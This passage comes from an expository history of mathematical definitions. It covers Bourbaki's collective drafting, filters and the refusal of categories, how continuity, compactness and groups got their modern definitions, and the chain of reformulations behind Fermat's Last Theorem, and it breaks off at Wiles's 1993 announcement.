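| 1937 | It discusses Mandelbrojt's draft, returns to some of Weil's definitions and asks Dieudonné for another |
| 1938 | It asks Dieudonné for an almost final version |
| 1940 | The book appears, nearly identical to Dieudonné's last draft |

### How Cartan came to define filters

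One definition in that book was new. In calculus, a function f is continuous at a point p exactly when, for every sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … that approaches p, the values f(x₁), f(x₂), f(x₃), … approach f(p). Bourbaki wanted definitions for much more general spaces, which may have no notion of distance and specify only which sets count as neighbourhoods of each point. In such a space, f is continuous at p if every neighbourhood of f(p) contains all the values f takes on some neighbourhood of p.

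In these spaces the sequence test can give the wrong answer. On the real numbers, for example, let a neighbourhood of 0 be any set that contains 0 and leaves out at most countably many numbers, meaning numbers that could be listed as first, second, third and so on. For any other number, let every set that contains it be a neighbourhood. No sequence of nonzero numbers approaches 0, because removing all its terms from the real numbers still leaves a neighbourhood of 0. Now let f be 1 at 0 and 0 everywhere else. This function passes the sequence test at 0, since the only sequences that approach 0 eventually stay there. But f is not continuous at 0, because every neighbourhood of 0 contains nonzero numbers.

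Cartan solved the problem by replacing sequences with filters, which are collections of sets. *Théorème de Tychonoff* defines a filter as a nonempty collection of nonempty sets in which the overlap of any two members is a member, and so is any set that contains a member. A filter converges to p if every neighbourhood of p belongs to it. Every sequence gives a filter, made up of the sets that contain all its terms from some point on, but some filters do not come from sequences. In the example, the sets that leave out at most countably many numbers form a filter that converges to 0. One of its members is the set of all nonzero numbers, where f is always 0, so the values of f along this filter do not approach f(0) = 1. This shows that f is discontinuous at 0, which no sequence can show.

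Cartan introduced filters at the 1937 congress, when the group was already working on several related problems. In his draft, Mandelbrojt needed to define when a space has no gaps. The fractions have a gap at √2, for example, because 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … get ever closer together without approaching any fraction. To describe gaps without using distance, he used "Cauchy families", which are collections of overlapping sets, some of them as small as one likes. Weil had used these families in his own work, and John von Neumann had defined them in 1935. Members also wanted to describe compact spaces, which generalize closed intervals of finite length, using some generalized kind of sequence. Filters solved both problems. The group at first called them "suites boumiques", but Dieudonné's next draft already called them filters.

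Bourbaki encouraged Cartan to publish the idea under his own name. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography wrongly says that the treatise left filters out. Ricotier quotes the book's four equivalent conditions for a space to be compact, two of which use filters. Other mathematicians later solved the problem of sequences with a different notion, called nets, and in 1955 the two approaches turned out to be equivalent. The problem could therefore be solved with more than one definition.

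Cartan was not responsible for any of the topology drafts, but he saw Mandelbrojt's difficulty because Bourbaki expected all its members to take part in everything. Workers on separate branches of a tree of subquestions cannot do this.

### The refusal of categories

Bourbaki was less successful with category theory, even though Samuel Eilenberg, one of the theory's creators, was a member. A category consists of objects, maps between them, and a rule for composing the maps. Sets and functions form a category, as do groups and the maps that preserve their operations. A functor translates one category into another. This language would have suited a treatise about the unity of mathematics, and Grothendieck, who joined in the 1950s, used it throughout his work.

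The group gradually found that it needed categories. Several of its books used the same construction, the inductive limit, which combines a growing family of objects into one. For example, the numbers with one decimal place lie inside those with two, which lie inside those with three, and so on, and together they make up all the finite decimals. In 1956 the members realized that they could state the general theorems about such limits well only in the language of categories. They planned a chapter on categories, and by 1959 a draft included the remark that inductive limits belonged only in that chapter.

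The chapter never appeared, and historians and former members give several reasons. One is that category theory conflicted with Bourbaki's own concept of structure. In category theory, one must specify which maps go with which objects, but a structure does not always determine this. For example, if a group also has a notion of nearness, its maps could be required to respect only the operation, or to be continuous as well. Eilenberg wrote in a memo, probably in 1951, that the two methods were in "competition". He had failed to find a general definition that would reconcile them, and advised leaving categories for a later part of the treatise.

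By then the group had also put years into a formal theory of structures. Jacques Dixmier vetoed the chapter on it in 1956 because he thought the theory irrelevant, but withdrew his veto at the last moment. He told Krömer that the group published the chapter simply because they had done so much work on it. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, the formal concept had no mathematical value in the treatise or anywhere else, although the informal idea of structure was very influential. A year after the veto, the members were reluctant to give up structures for categories "without very serious reasons".

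Another obstacle was that Bourbaki had built everything on sets, and the category of all sets is too large to be a set. Grothendieck proposed an extra axiom that provides "universes", sets large enough to contain all the usual constructions. In 1959 everyone at the congress except Cartan welcomed the idea. That should have removed the difficulty, so the size of the category does not explain why the group still published nothing.

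Krömer thinks personal reasons were decisive, above all Weil's opposition. Weil was absent from the enthusiastic discussions of 1955 and 1959 but present at the reluctant one of 1957. This pattern suggests that he influenced the group, but Krömer admits that explicit evidence of Weil's attitude is scarce. After Grothendieck left the group, by early 1961, an anonymous text complained of "systematic opposition" to his point of view. The historian Liliane Beaulieu attributes the text to Serge Lang, a member of the group.

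Borel gives a more practical explanation. In March 1957, at what members later called the "Congress of the inflexible functor", Grothendieck objected to a short draft on sheaves and proposed two books of foundations instead. Three months later he brought drafts of 98 and 164 pages, the first labelled "Chapter 0", and warned that much more algebra would be needed. Members feared that he would add still earlier chapters, numbered −1 and −2. After a year of almost no progress, they decided to list the facts about curved spaces that later books would need, and to prove them for themselves without publishing the proofs.

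The order of the treatise made basic concepts hard to change. Each book could refer only to earlier ones, so introducing categories at the start would have meant rewriting much of what followed. Leaving them out limited Bourbaki's 1980 text on homological algebra. Categories were by then standard in that subject, but the text could not rely on them because the treatise had never introduced them.

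### What the members divided

Bourbaki's members divided the writing but judged definitions together. One person at a time produced a draft, and Borel estimates that Dieudonné wrote more than any two or three other members combined. The group met for about four weeks a year and argued for some seven hours a day, so someone who attended everything spent close to 200 hours a year on other people's drafts. Members could stay for decades, until compulsory retirement at fifty. A specialist wrote the first draft, but people from other fields decided whether its concepts were useful enough to keep, in line with one of the group's mottoes, "the control of the specialists by the nonspecialists".

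The volume on root systems, which are highly symmetric arrangements of vectors, shows what this process could achieve. The first draft was about 70 pages long, and its author was almost apologetic about such a specialized topic. The next draft was about 130 pages, and one member complained that Bourbaki was spending too much time on it. The published book has 288 pages and became one of the group's most successful. Borel says that about seven members worked on it very actively and that none of them could have written it alone.

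This is good evidence for the community view, at least about judging and improving concepts. Supporters of the one-mind view could reply that a single person introduced filters, and that members generally agreed that Weil had the whole plan in mind almost from the start. The claim about Weil is hard to accept literally, since the archives show that the plans for sets, topology and the real numbers kept changing and that the group replaced some of his drafts. There is less support for the tree view, because although written drafts passed from one person to another, the next author had usually heard the argument about the last one. Dieudonné believed that he would have done less than a quarter of his own mathematics if Bourbaki had not made him write about subjects he knew nothing about.

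As the group moved on to specialized topics in the 1950s, it became harder for every member to follow all the work. Members discussed giving each book to a smaller team but were reluctant to do so.

Filters were also an exception, because Bourbaki mostly organized existing mathematics. Borel says that the *Éléments* were meant to provide foundations for research, not to suggest new directions for it, and that Grothendieck's plan was different because it tried to anticipate future developments. In 1935, when Weil was due to write about topology, he hoped that a forthcoming book by Pavel Alexandroff and Heinz Hopf would spare the group a delicate part of the work.

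## How continuity, compactness and groups got their present definitions

When Bourbaki's members argued about definitions, they were often choosing among existing ones. Continuity, compactness and groups all had rival definitions before the present ones became standard. In each case, someone had proposed the idea behind the present definition, or something close to it, decades before most mathematicians adopted it.

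### Continuity

Informally, a function is continuous if its graph has no jumps. Mathematicians made this exact in several ways:

| Date | Who | A function f is continuous if |
|---|---|---|
| 1817 | Bernard Bolzano | for every x in a range, f(x + ω) − f(x) is smaller than any given quantity once ω is small enough |
| 1821 | Augustin-Louis Cauchy | between given limits, an infinitely small increase in x produces an infinitely small increase in f(x) |
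| From 1861 | Karl Weierstrass, in lectures | at each point a, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of f(a) whenever x is within δ of a |
| After 1914 | Topologists | for every open set V, the inputs that f sends into V form an open set |

A set of numbers is open if, for each member, all numbers close enough to it are also in the set. Suppose f(x) is 0 for negative x and 1 for all other x. The numbers between ½ and 2 form an open set, and the numbers that f sends into this set are exactly 0 and the positive numbers. These do not form an open set, because they include 0 but not the negative numbers arbitrarily close to it, so f is not continuous.

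Bolzano wanted to prove, without relying on pictures, that a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another is zero somewhere in between. He worked in relative isolation in Bohemia, according to *A pedagogical history of compactness* (Raman-Sundström, 2010), while Cauchy's definition appeared in an influential Paris textbook. Cauchy's definition applied to an interval and not to a single point, as the Oxford historian Christopher Hollings points out, which left it unclear whether the same bound on the change in x had to work across the whole interval. For example, to keep x² within 1 of its original value, one can change x by about 0.05 near x = 10, but by only about 0.0005 near x = 1,000. Weierstrass's wording makes it possible to state whether this bound, δ, may depend on the point. A similar ambiguity about infinite sums took much longer to clear up.

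### Cauchy's theorem about sums

In the same textbook, Cauchy stated that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is also continuous. He split the sum s(x) into the sum of the first n terms, sₙ(x), and a remainder, rₙ(x). A small change in x changes sₙ(x) only slightly, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. He reasoned that the remainder is small if n is large, so it cannot change much either, and therefore s(x) changes only slightly.

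In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel remarked that the theorem "suffers exceptions", as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts. His example was

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …

Every term is continuous, and the series adds up to x/2 for x between −π and π. The sum therefore approaches π/2 as x rises to π. At x = π every term is 0, so the sum is 0, and just beyond π it starts again from −π/2, a total drop of π. Joseph Fourier already knew of such series, according to nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*.

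Abel was trying to treat the binomial series rigorously at the time. He proved continuity separately for power series, the kind he needed, and did not say which step of Cauchy's proof was wrong.

The faulty step is easier to see if x measures the distance from the jump, which turns Abel's series into sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …. The partial sums stay within 0.1 of the full sum after roughly 10 terms at x = 1 and 1,000 terms at x = 0.01. At x = 0 every term is zero, so no terms are needed. Cauchy's proof uses the same n for a point and its neighbours, but no single n makes the remainder small at 0 and at every point near it.

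Philipp Seidel showed in 1847 that if the sum of a series of continuous functions has a jump, the series must converge arbitrarily slowly near it. George Stokes published a similar analysis the same year. The condition that prevents such jumps is now called uniform convergence. A series converges if for every x and every ε > 0 there is an N such that the remainder is below ε from the N-th term on. Uniform convergence also requires that, for each ε, the same N works for every x.

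With this condition, Cauchy's proof works. For some n, the remainder is below ε/3 everywhere. Between any point a and a point close enough to it, the finite sum sₙ changes by less than ε/3. The remainders at the two points each add less than ε/3, so s changes by less than ε.

Cauchy returned to the theorem only in 1853. He now required the sum of the terms from n to any later n′ to become "always" infinitely small. He discussed the series above without mentioning Abel. *Cauchy's continuum* (2011) describes how he tested it at x = 1/n, letting x shrink as n grew. Comparing the remainder there with an integral shows that it approaches about 0.62 rather than zero, so the series fails the new condition and is no longer an exception to the theorem.

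Weierstrass arrived at uniform convergence in a different way. In an 1861 course at a Berlin trade institute, he asked when a series can be differentiated term by term, and required the same n to work for all x. Viertel (2020), in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures*, knows of no place where Weierstrass refers to Cauchy's theorem, Seidel or Stokes. The idea spread slowly, mostly through students' notes. In 1865 a textbook by Reinhold Hoppe, who taught in Berlin, still used Weierstrass's phrase "convergence at the same rate" in another sense, to compare how fast two series converge.

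Finding the faulty step in Cauchy's proof would have made a good subquestion for a short-lived worker. The worker would have needed only the proof, Abel's series and some knowledge of calculus, and the task follows the pattern Lakatos described, in which a counterexample leads to a hidden lemma. Yet 21 years passed between Abel's remark and Seidel's answer. Several people found the concept of uniform convergence, apparently independently, so it didn't depend on one exceptional person.

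Cauchy's problem alone could not show that uniform convergence was the best condition, because a weaker one is enough to prove that the sum is continuous. Uniform convergence requires every n from some point on to be suitable for a given ε, but the proof needs only one suitable n for each ε. Viertel notes that one student's record of Weierstrass's 1865 lectures, read literally, states only the weaker condition. The stronger condition is worth having because, unlike the weaker one, it also guarantees that the series can be integrated term by term.

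### Compactness

Weierstrass also proved that a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, reaches a greatest value. The theorem fails without the endpoint 0, since 1/x then grows without limit. Compactness is the property of the interval that makes the theorem hold, and mathematicians described it in two main ways.

The first uses limit points. A point is a limit point of a set if every neighbourhood of it contains infinitely many members of the set. Weierstrass proved that every infinite subset of a bounded interval has a limit point.

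The second uses coverings. In his 1894 thesis, Émile Borel proved that if infinitely many intervals cover a closed, bounded interval, so that every point lies strictly inside at least one of them, then finitely many of them cover it. Leaving out 0 makes a difference here too. The intervals from ½ to 2, from ⅓ to 2, from ¼ to 2 and so on cover every number greater than 0 and up to 1, but any finite selection misses some numbers close to 0.

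Borel's result lets us prove facts about a whole closed, bounded interval from facts about small parts of it. If f is continuous on [a, b], every point of [a, b] lies inside an open interval on which f varies by less than 1. By Borel's result, finitely many of these open intervals cover [a, b], so f is bounded.

The modern theorem that a set of real numbers is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded is named after Eduard Heine and Borel. According to Raman-Sundström, Heine did not prove it. He used a similar argument in 1872 to prove a theorem that Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet had already proved in lectures in 1852. Pierre Cousin, who extended Borel's result to the plane in 1895, received little credit.

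Maurice Fréchet wanted to extend Weierstrass's theorem to spaces whose points might be functions or curves. Requiring a set to be closed and bounded was not enough in such spaces. The functions x, x², x³, … on the interval from 0 to 1 all stay between 0 and 1, but their values approach 0 for x below 1 and equal 1 at x = 1. No subsequence converges uniformly, because its limit would have to be continuous.

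Fréchet's first definition of compactness, in 1904, came from a false claim by Arthur Schoenflies that if each set in a sequence of nonempty closed sets contains the next, some point belongs to all of them. The sets of all numbers from 1 upwards, from 2 upwards, from 3 upwards and so on are a counterexample. Moore (2008) explains in *The emergence of open sets, closed sets, and limit points* that Fréchet called a set compact if the claim held in it. In his 1906 thesis, Fréchet instead called a set compact if each of its infinite subsets has a limit point, which may lie outside the set. Late in life he wrote that he had "completely forgotten" why he chose the word.

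In 1923 Pavel Alexandroff and Pavel Urysohn proposed the definition now in use, under which a space is compact if, whenever open sets cover it, finitely many of those sets cover it. They called such a space "bicompact" to distinguish their notion from Fréchet's. The two notions agree on any space with a distance, provided the limit points belong to the space.

They differ on a space S built from Georg Cantor's infinite ordinal numbers. S is uncountable and ordered, every nonempty subset has a first member, and only countably many members come before any given one. For each member α, the members before α form an open set, and together these sets cover S. Any finite number of them contain only the members before the largest α chosen. There are only countably many such members, so finitely many of the sets cannot cover S, and S is not compact in the modern sense.

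S does satisfy the limit-point definition. Any infinite subset contains an increasing sequence. Only countably many members of S come before at least one term of the sequence, so some member comes after all the terms. The first such member is a limit point, because every neighbourhood of it contains terms of the sequence.

Fréchet's own problem could not have settled which definition to use, because continuous functions on S also reach a greatest value. One of the main arguments for the covering definition came from products. A point in a product of spaces consists of one point from each space, so a square is the product of two intervals. The functions from the interval [0, 1] to itself form a product with one copy of [0, 1] for every x in [0, 1]. In 1935 Andrey Tychonoff stated that any product of compact spaces is compact in the covering sense, even if it has infinitely many factors.

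A sequence in such a product may have no convergent subsequence. Raman-Sundström gives an example in which fₙ(x) is the n-th binary digit of x. For any subsequence of f₁, f₂, f₃, …, one can choose an x whose digits in the corresponding places alternate between 0 and 1, so the subsequence does not converge at that x. This product still satisfies Fréchet's limit-point definition, but in the early 1950s mathematicians found two spaces that each satisfy the definition while their product does not.

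Many people had parts of this theory, but nobody in 1906 could have known how much products would matter. Around 1905 Fréchet's supervisor, Jacques Hadamard, suggested thinking in terms of neighbourhoods, which is close to the approach mathematicians later adopted. Open sets were also easy to overlook, though their definition is simple. Richard Dedekind defined them in a manuscript written in the 1860s or early 1870s but not published until 1931. Giuseppe Peano in 1887 and Camille Jordan in 1892 defined the interior points of a set, but Moore remarks that neither named the sets that consist only of interior points. Henri Lebesgue named open sets in 1902, but was still stating Borel's theorem for intervals in 1928.

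A tree of workers could easily have asked whether the two definitions ever disagree, or whether products preserve them. Deciding to give those questions more weight than Fréchet's would have been harder.

### Groups

The group concept grew out of the study of equations. Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange counted the values an expression can take when its variables are rearranged. There are 24 ways to rearrange the variables in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but they give only three different expressions. Eight of the rearrangements leave the expression as it was, and 24/8 = 3. Performing one of those eight after another gives one of the eight again, which is the property Évariste Galois required of a group.

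| Date | Who | What a group is |
|---|---|---|
| 1832, printed in 1846 | Galois | A set of rearrangements that contains ST whenever it contains S and T |
| 1845 | Cauchy, who called it a "system of conjugate substitutions" | All the rearrangements one can make by combining some given ones |
| 1854 | Arthur Cayley | A set of different symbols, including 1, that contains the product of any two of them, where a(bc) = (ab)c |
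| 1882 | Walther Dyck | Everything one can form by combining some given operations and their inverses, subject to given relations |
| 1882 | Heinrich Weber | Finitely many elements of any kind, with a rule for multiplying them such that a(bc) = (ab)c, and ab = ac or ba = ca only if b = c |
| 1896 | Weber | The same, but possibly infinite, in which case ax = b and xa = b must also have solutions |

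Galois added his explanation of "group" to his manuscript on the night before his fatal duel. Siméon Denis Poisson had already refereed the paper for the Paris Academy, and had to work out for himself what the word meant.

Cayley's definition looks modern but is unclear about what the symbols are. Neumann (1999), in *What groups were*, points out that if they are operations, as Cayley's language suggests, the rule a(bc) = (ab)c holds automatically, so stating it is unnecessary. Cayley had recognized that matrices and quaternions, a kind of four-dimensional number, could also form groups, but his 1854 papers "had little impact", according to MacTutor's *The development of group theory*.

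Mathematicians could reasonably ignore the definition. Cayley essentially proved in the same year that every group has the same structure as a group of rearrangements, since multiplying by a fixed element rearranges the group's elements. A reader who cared only about finite groups could conclude that the abstract definition added nothing.

The abstract definition of a group became more useful as mathematicians found structures in number theory and geometry that behaved like groups of rearrangements but did not rearrange anything obvious. In 1870 Leopold Kronecker stated rules for objects in number theory whose order of multiplication does not matter. His rules were nearly the same as Weber's, but he did not call the objects a group. Weber made that connection in 1882, in a paper about which primes certain quadratic expressions can produce.

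Quotient groups were another reason for the abstract definition. One forms a quotient by treating certain elements as equal. For example, the symmetries of ten separate squares rearrange 40 corners. If one treats a half-turn of any square as the same as a half-turn of any other, the result is still a group, but representing it by rearrangements takes at least 2,048 objects. The abstract definition lets one calculate in the group without first finding those objects.

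Dyck built on Cayley's 1878 remark that a group is defined by "the laws of combination" of its symbols, which he quoted at the head of his paper. For example, a single operation a with the relation a⁴ = 1 generates the four rotations of a square, and without the relation it generates an infinite group. Weber's 1882 definition covered only finite groups. Under its rules, multiplying the elements of a finite set by a gives a different result for each element, so every element appears among the results and ax = b always has a solution. The positive integers under multiplication obey the same rules, but 2x = 3 has no solution among them. Weber used the positive integers as his example in 1896, when he added the requirement that ax = b always have a solution.

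Much of this work could have been split into small tasks. One worker could have gone through a proof about rearrangements and listed the properties it used. Another could have checked whether Weber's rules were still enough for infinite sets. But someone first had to think that objects in number theory and rearrangements of roots might belong to one theory. Kronecker worked on both and apparently did not try to unite them. According to MacTutor's *The abstract group concept*, the British work that followed Cayley and the German work that followed Kronecker had little influence on each other. William Burnside's 1897 book, the leading English one on groups, still described group elements as operations. *Undergraduate algebra in nineteenth-century Oxford* (2017) found no evidence that students there were studying truly abstract algebra by 1900.

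### What the delays show

The delays are weaker evidence than they first appear that definitions are hard to judge, because some came from slow communication. Galois's definition took 14 years to reach print, and Dedekind's open sets took about 60. A tree of workers with a shared archive could have avoided this kind of delay.

Cayley's case is more informative, because his paper was in print and he was a prominent mathematician. Readers who judged his definition by the groups they already knew had little reason to adopt it. Anyone who judged compactness by Fréchet's original theorem would have found nothing wrong with defining it by limit points. Judges who each took a small piece of the question would probably have reached the same conclusions, and so would a single expert. A larger effort could have found some of the later uses sooner, but only by developing much of the later mathematics.

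Histories like these also tend to start from today's definition and look back for its first appearance. The mathematician Harold Edwards warned in *Abel's View of Abel's Theorem* that historians tend to see earlier mathematicians as "struggling with inadequate methods" to reach today's understanding. For example, *Galois Groups in the work of Mira Fernandes* (2011) credits Cayley with defining a finite abstract group in 1854, while *Undergraduate algebra in nineteenth-century Oxford* calls the same definition "by no means abstract".

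Historians also disagree about whether Cauchy made a mistake in 1821. Some think he required convergence only at ordinary numbers, so his theorem was false until he changed it in 1853. Others think his variables could also take infinitely small values, and that he meant the stronger condition from the start. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) argues that modern definitions of uniform convergence fit his text badly because he reasoned with infinitesimals.

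Even the date of a definition can be misleading. An article by Weierstrass dated 1841, which many accounts credit with introducing uniform convergence, was first printed in 1894, in his collected works. Viertel suspects that someone revised it in between. The article uses vertical bars for absolute values, which don't appear in students' notes of Weierstrass's lectures until about 1870, and a word for "uniform" that first appears in notes from 1870–71.

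Losing definitions receive less attention, which makes early readers look like worse judges than they were, because nobody remembers the proposals they were right to ignore. Moore's history, a partial exception, describes attempts to base topology on limits, accumulation points, neighbourhoods, closures and derived sets, as well as open sets. Some of the alternatives were mathematically no worse than open sets. Kazimierz Kuratowski's 1922 axioms for closures, for example, describe exactly the spaces that mathematicians now define by open sets. Wacław Sierpiński chose open sets for his 1928 textbook because he found them "simpler and more intuitive".

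## Fermat's Last Theorem as a series of reformulations

The definitions of continuity, compactness and groups changed while mathematicians were using them, but Fermat's Last Theorem has kept the same statement since about 1637: aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in nonzero whole numbers if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, together with a second paper written with Richard Taylor. The proof depends on a series of reformulations in which several mathematicians, over 40 years, replaced one question with another that different methods could address. The last question was whether one finite number is less than or equal to another.

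The theorem only needs to be proved for prime exponents p ≥ 5. A solution with exponent 15, for example, gives a solution with exponent 5, because a¹⁵ = (a³)⁵. Earlier mathematicians had already proved the theorem for exponents 3 and 4.

### Elliptic curves and modular forms

An elliptic curve over the rational numbers is a smooth curve such as y² = x³ + x + 1, together with one point at infinity. The right-hand side is a cubic with rational coefficients and no repeated root, and some equations also have terms in y or xy. For each prime q, let b(q) be q + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo q. A straight line has q + 1 points modulo q, including its point at infinity, so b(q) measures how far the curve's count differs from a line's.

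Modular forms come from a different part of mathematics. The ones needed here are smooth functions f on the upper half of the complex plane that satisfy

f((rz + s)/(tz + u)) = (tz + u)² f(z)

for all whole numbers r, s, t and u such that ru − st = 1 and t is a multiple of a fixed number N, the level of the form. They must also vanish at certain points on the edge of the half-plane. In NOVA's *The Proof* (1997), a television documentary, the number theorist Barry Mazur remarks that these functions have so many symmetries that their existence seems accidental. At levels 1 to 10 there are none except zero. At level 11 there is one, apart from its multiples. With X standing for e²ᵖⁱᶻ, where the p in the exponent is the number π, it is

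X(1 − X)²(1 − X²)²(1 − X³)² … × (1 − X¹¹)²(1 − X²²)² … = X − 2X² − X³ + 2X⁴ + X⁵ + 2X⁶ − 2X⁷ − …

Ribet, in *Galois representations and modular forms*, compares its coefficients with the curve y² + y = x³ − x²:

| Prime q | Points modulo q | b(q) | Coefficient of X to the power q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| 13 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

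The agreement continues for every prime except 11 (the curve is not smooth modulo 11). An elliptic curve is modular if its values b(q) match the coefficients of some modular form in this way for all but finitely many primes q.

Yutaka Taniyama raised tentative questions about such a link at a conference in Japan in 1955, and Goro Shimura conjectured in the early 1960s that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers is modular. According to Wiles (1995), in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, the conjecture became widely known only when André Weil published it in 1967, as an exercise for the interested reader. Weil also gave theoretical evidence for it by proving that certain conditions every modular curve must satisfy are enough to make a curve modular. None of this work concerned Fermat's equation. Later mathematicians could use the conjecture as a statement about matching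 two lists of numbers, without knowing how Shimura or Weil came to believe it.

### Why Frey's curve looked impossible

Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, where a, b and c have no common factor. In 1985 Gerhard Frey argued that the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

could not be modular. Yves Hellegouarch had connected Fermat's equation with curves of this kind since the late 1960s. But Rubin and Silverberg, in *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures*, explain that Hellegouarch used known results about Fermat's equation to prove facts about elliptic curves. Frey wanted to go in the other direction.

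The right-hand side of Frey's equation is zero when x is 0, aᵖ or −bᵖ. The gaps between these three roots are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, which equals cᵖ. The discriminant of a cubic is the product of the squares of the gaps between its roots, so here it is (abc)²ᵖ. After a suitable choice of a, b and c, simplifying the equation as far as possible divides this number by 2⁸. Every odd prime that divides the result therefore divides it at least 2p times. By 1993 computer calculations had ruled out exponents up to four million, so for any remaining exponent each of these primes would divide it more than eight million times.

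The conductor of an elliptic curve is a smaller number with the same prime factors as its discriminant, and for a modular curve it is also the level of the matching modular form. Frey's curve would be semistable, which means that no prime divides its conductor more than once. Solutions do exist for exponent 2, so the construction can be illustrated there. The solution 4² + 3² = 5² gives y² = x(x − 16)(x + 9), a modular curve with conductor 15 and discriminant 15⁴.

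An elliptic curve can have an unusual discriminant and still be modular. For example, the curve y² + y = x³ − x² − 10x − 20 is modular, and its discriminant is −11⁵, a perfect fifth power. Frey gave reasons for thinking that the curve built from a solution to Fermat's equation could not be modular, and left the proof to experts on modular forms.

### Serre's conjecture and Ribet's theorem

In a letter of August 1985, Jean-Pierre Serre, who had supplied many of Grothendieck's problems, turned Frey's suspicion into an exact statement about Galois representations. Two points on an elliptic curve can be added by a rule based on the line through them. For p² points with complex coordinates, adding p copies of the point gives zero. The coordinates of these points are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients, so the permutations of roots that Galois studied also permute the points. Each permutation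 acts as a 2 × 2 matrix of remainders modulo p. Together these matrices form the curve's mod p representation, which determines the remainder of b(q) modulo p for almost every prime q. A modular form also has mod p representations, which determine the remainders of its coefficients in the same way.

In the discriminant of Frey's curve, the exponent of every odd prime other than p is a multiple of p, so the curve's mod p representation is unramified at those primes. Serre conjectured that if a prime q divides the level N of a modular form exactly once, and the form's mod p representation is unramified at q, then some form of level N/q has the same mod p representation. A variant of the conjecture covers the case q = p.

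Suppose the primes dividing abc were 2, 3, 7 and 11. If Frey's curve were modular, its form would have level 2 × 3 × 7 × 11 = 462. Applying Serre's conjecture repeatedly would give forms of level 42, then 6, then 2. But there are no nonzero forms of level 2, so Frey's curve could not be modular. This argument works only if the mod p representation does not split into simpler pieces. An older theorem of Mazur's guarantees that the representation does not split for Frey's curve, whereas the mod 5 representation of the curve with discriminant −11⁵ does split.

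Mathematicians nicknamed Serre's statement "epsilon", the usual symbol for a small quantity, because they expected it to be easy to prove. Kenneth Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. He told NOVA that he had proved part of it and was trying to generalize his argument when he met Mazur for coffee. Mazur replied, "But you've done it already", and explained the small change that was needed.

Ribet's proof compares modular curves with another family of curves, built from relatives of the quaternions, modulo two different primes. Someone who wants to use his result can ignore these details. *Understanding Fermat's Last Theorem's Proofs* (2025) summarizes the result as the statement that if every semistable elliptic curve is modular, Fermat's Last Theorem is true. To prove the theorem, it was therefore enough to show that every semistable elliptic curve is modular, a statement that mentions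 neither Fermat's equation nor Frey's curve.

### From elliptic curves to two rings

Wiles began work as soon as he heard of Ribet's theorem. According to the citation for his 2016 Abel Prize, mathematicians widely believed at the time that the modularity conjecture was "completely inaccessible". Ribet explained to NOVA that one would like to count elliptic curves and modular ones in suitable packets and show that the numbers agree, but nobody could find a way to count them. Wiles solved this by counting Galois representations instead.

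Wiles first needed one representation that he knew to be modular. After several months of trying p = 2, he realized that Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had already proved what he needed for p = 3. If a curve's mod 3 representation does not split, that representation comes from a modular form. He could use this theorem without reworking the difficult theory behind it.

The next step was to lift this result from remainders modulo 3 to remainders modulo 9, 27 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, for instance, 3 is a square root of 2 modulo 7, and it lifts to 10 modulo 49, because 10² = 2 + 2 × 49. If Wiles could show that a curve's representation stayed modular at every power of 3, the curve would be modular, because the remainder of each b(q) modulo a large enough power of 3 determines b(q) itself. For example, b(101) must lie between −20 and 20, so its remainder modulo 81 determines it.

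A representation modulo 3 can have many lifts, and Mazur had found a way to treat them together while trying to understand some families of Galois representations that Haruzo Hida had constructed. He borrowed the idea of a deformation from algebraic geometry and showed that a single ring, R, describes all the lifts that satisfy chosen conditions. Each lift corresponds to exactly one map out of R. Another ring, T, does the same for those lifts that come from modular forms. Because R already describes the modular lifts, there is a natural map from R onto T. If this map is an isomorphism, meaning that the two rings are the same, then every lift that satisfies the conditions is modular.

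Mazur had conjectured this in some cases. Ribet knew the conjecture, but writes that he was astonished in 1993 that anyone could prove modularity by studying the map directly.

Wiles could use Mazur's definitions, but the theory did not yet cover all the curves he needed. In 1989 he asked his student Ravi Ramakrishna to extend it to another class of representations, called flat, and Ramakrishna finished in 1991. Wiles adapted other parts of the theory himself.

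The turning point came in the spring of 1991, when Wiles found he could compare the rings R and T using two numbers. Suppose exactly two modular forms with whole-number coefficients lift a given mod 3 representation, and their coefficients always agree modulo 9 but not always modulo 27. The first number measures this agreement, and here it is 9. The second counts the ways to vary the Galois representation of one of the forms very slightly while still meeting the chosen conditions. Wiles proved that if the second number is no larger than the first, R and T are the same. A lift that did not come from a modular form would make the second number greater than 9.

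With this criterion, Wiles could look for an upper bound on the size of a finite group, called a Selmer group, instead of comparing two infinite rings. He knew such problems well from Iwasawa theory, which he had studied as a graduate student, but he did not find the criterion by that theory's usual methods. He recalls that one of the two numbers came from a paper on commutative algebra that had struck him some years earlier, and that he learned how it was related to the other from an account of Grothendieck's duality theory.

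Some semistable curves still posed a difficulty because their mod 3 representation splits. In May 1993 Wiles was reading a paper by Mazur that mentioned a nineteenth-century construction, which led him to a way of replacing such a curve E with another semistable curve, E′, that has the same mod 5 representation but whose mod 3 representation does not split. The argument with p = 3 shows that E′ is modular, so the shared mod 5 representation is modular. The lifting argument with p = 5 then shows that E is modular. The method works only if the mod 5 representation of E does not split, but mathematicians already knew that curves for which both representations split are modular.

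### The gap and its repair

Wiles worked on the problem for about seven years, mostly in secret, before announcing the proof in three lectures in Cambridge in June 1993. In NOVA's interview *Solving Fermat*, he says that he carried the problem in his head from morning to night and that "too many spectators" would have destroyed his concentration.

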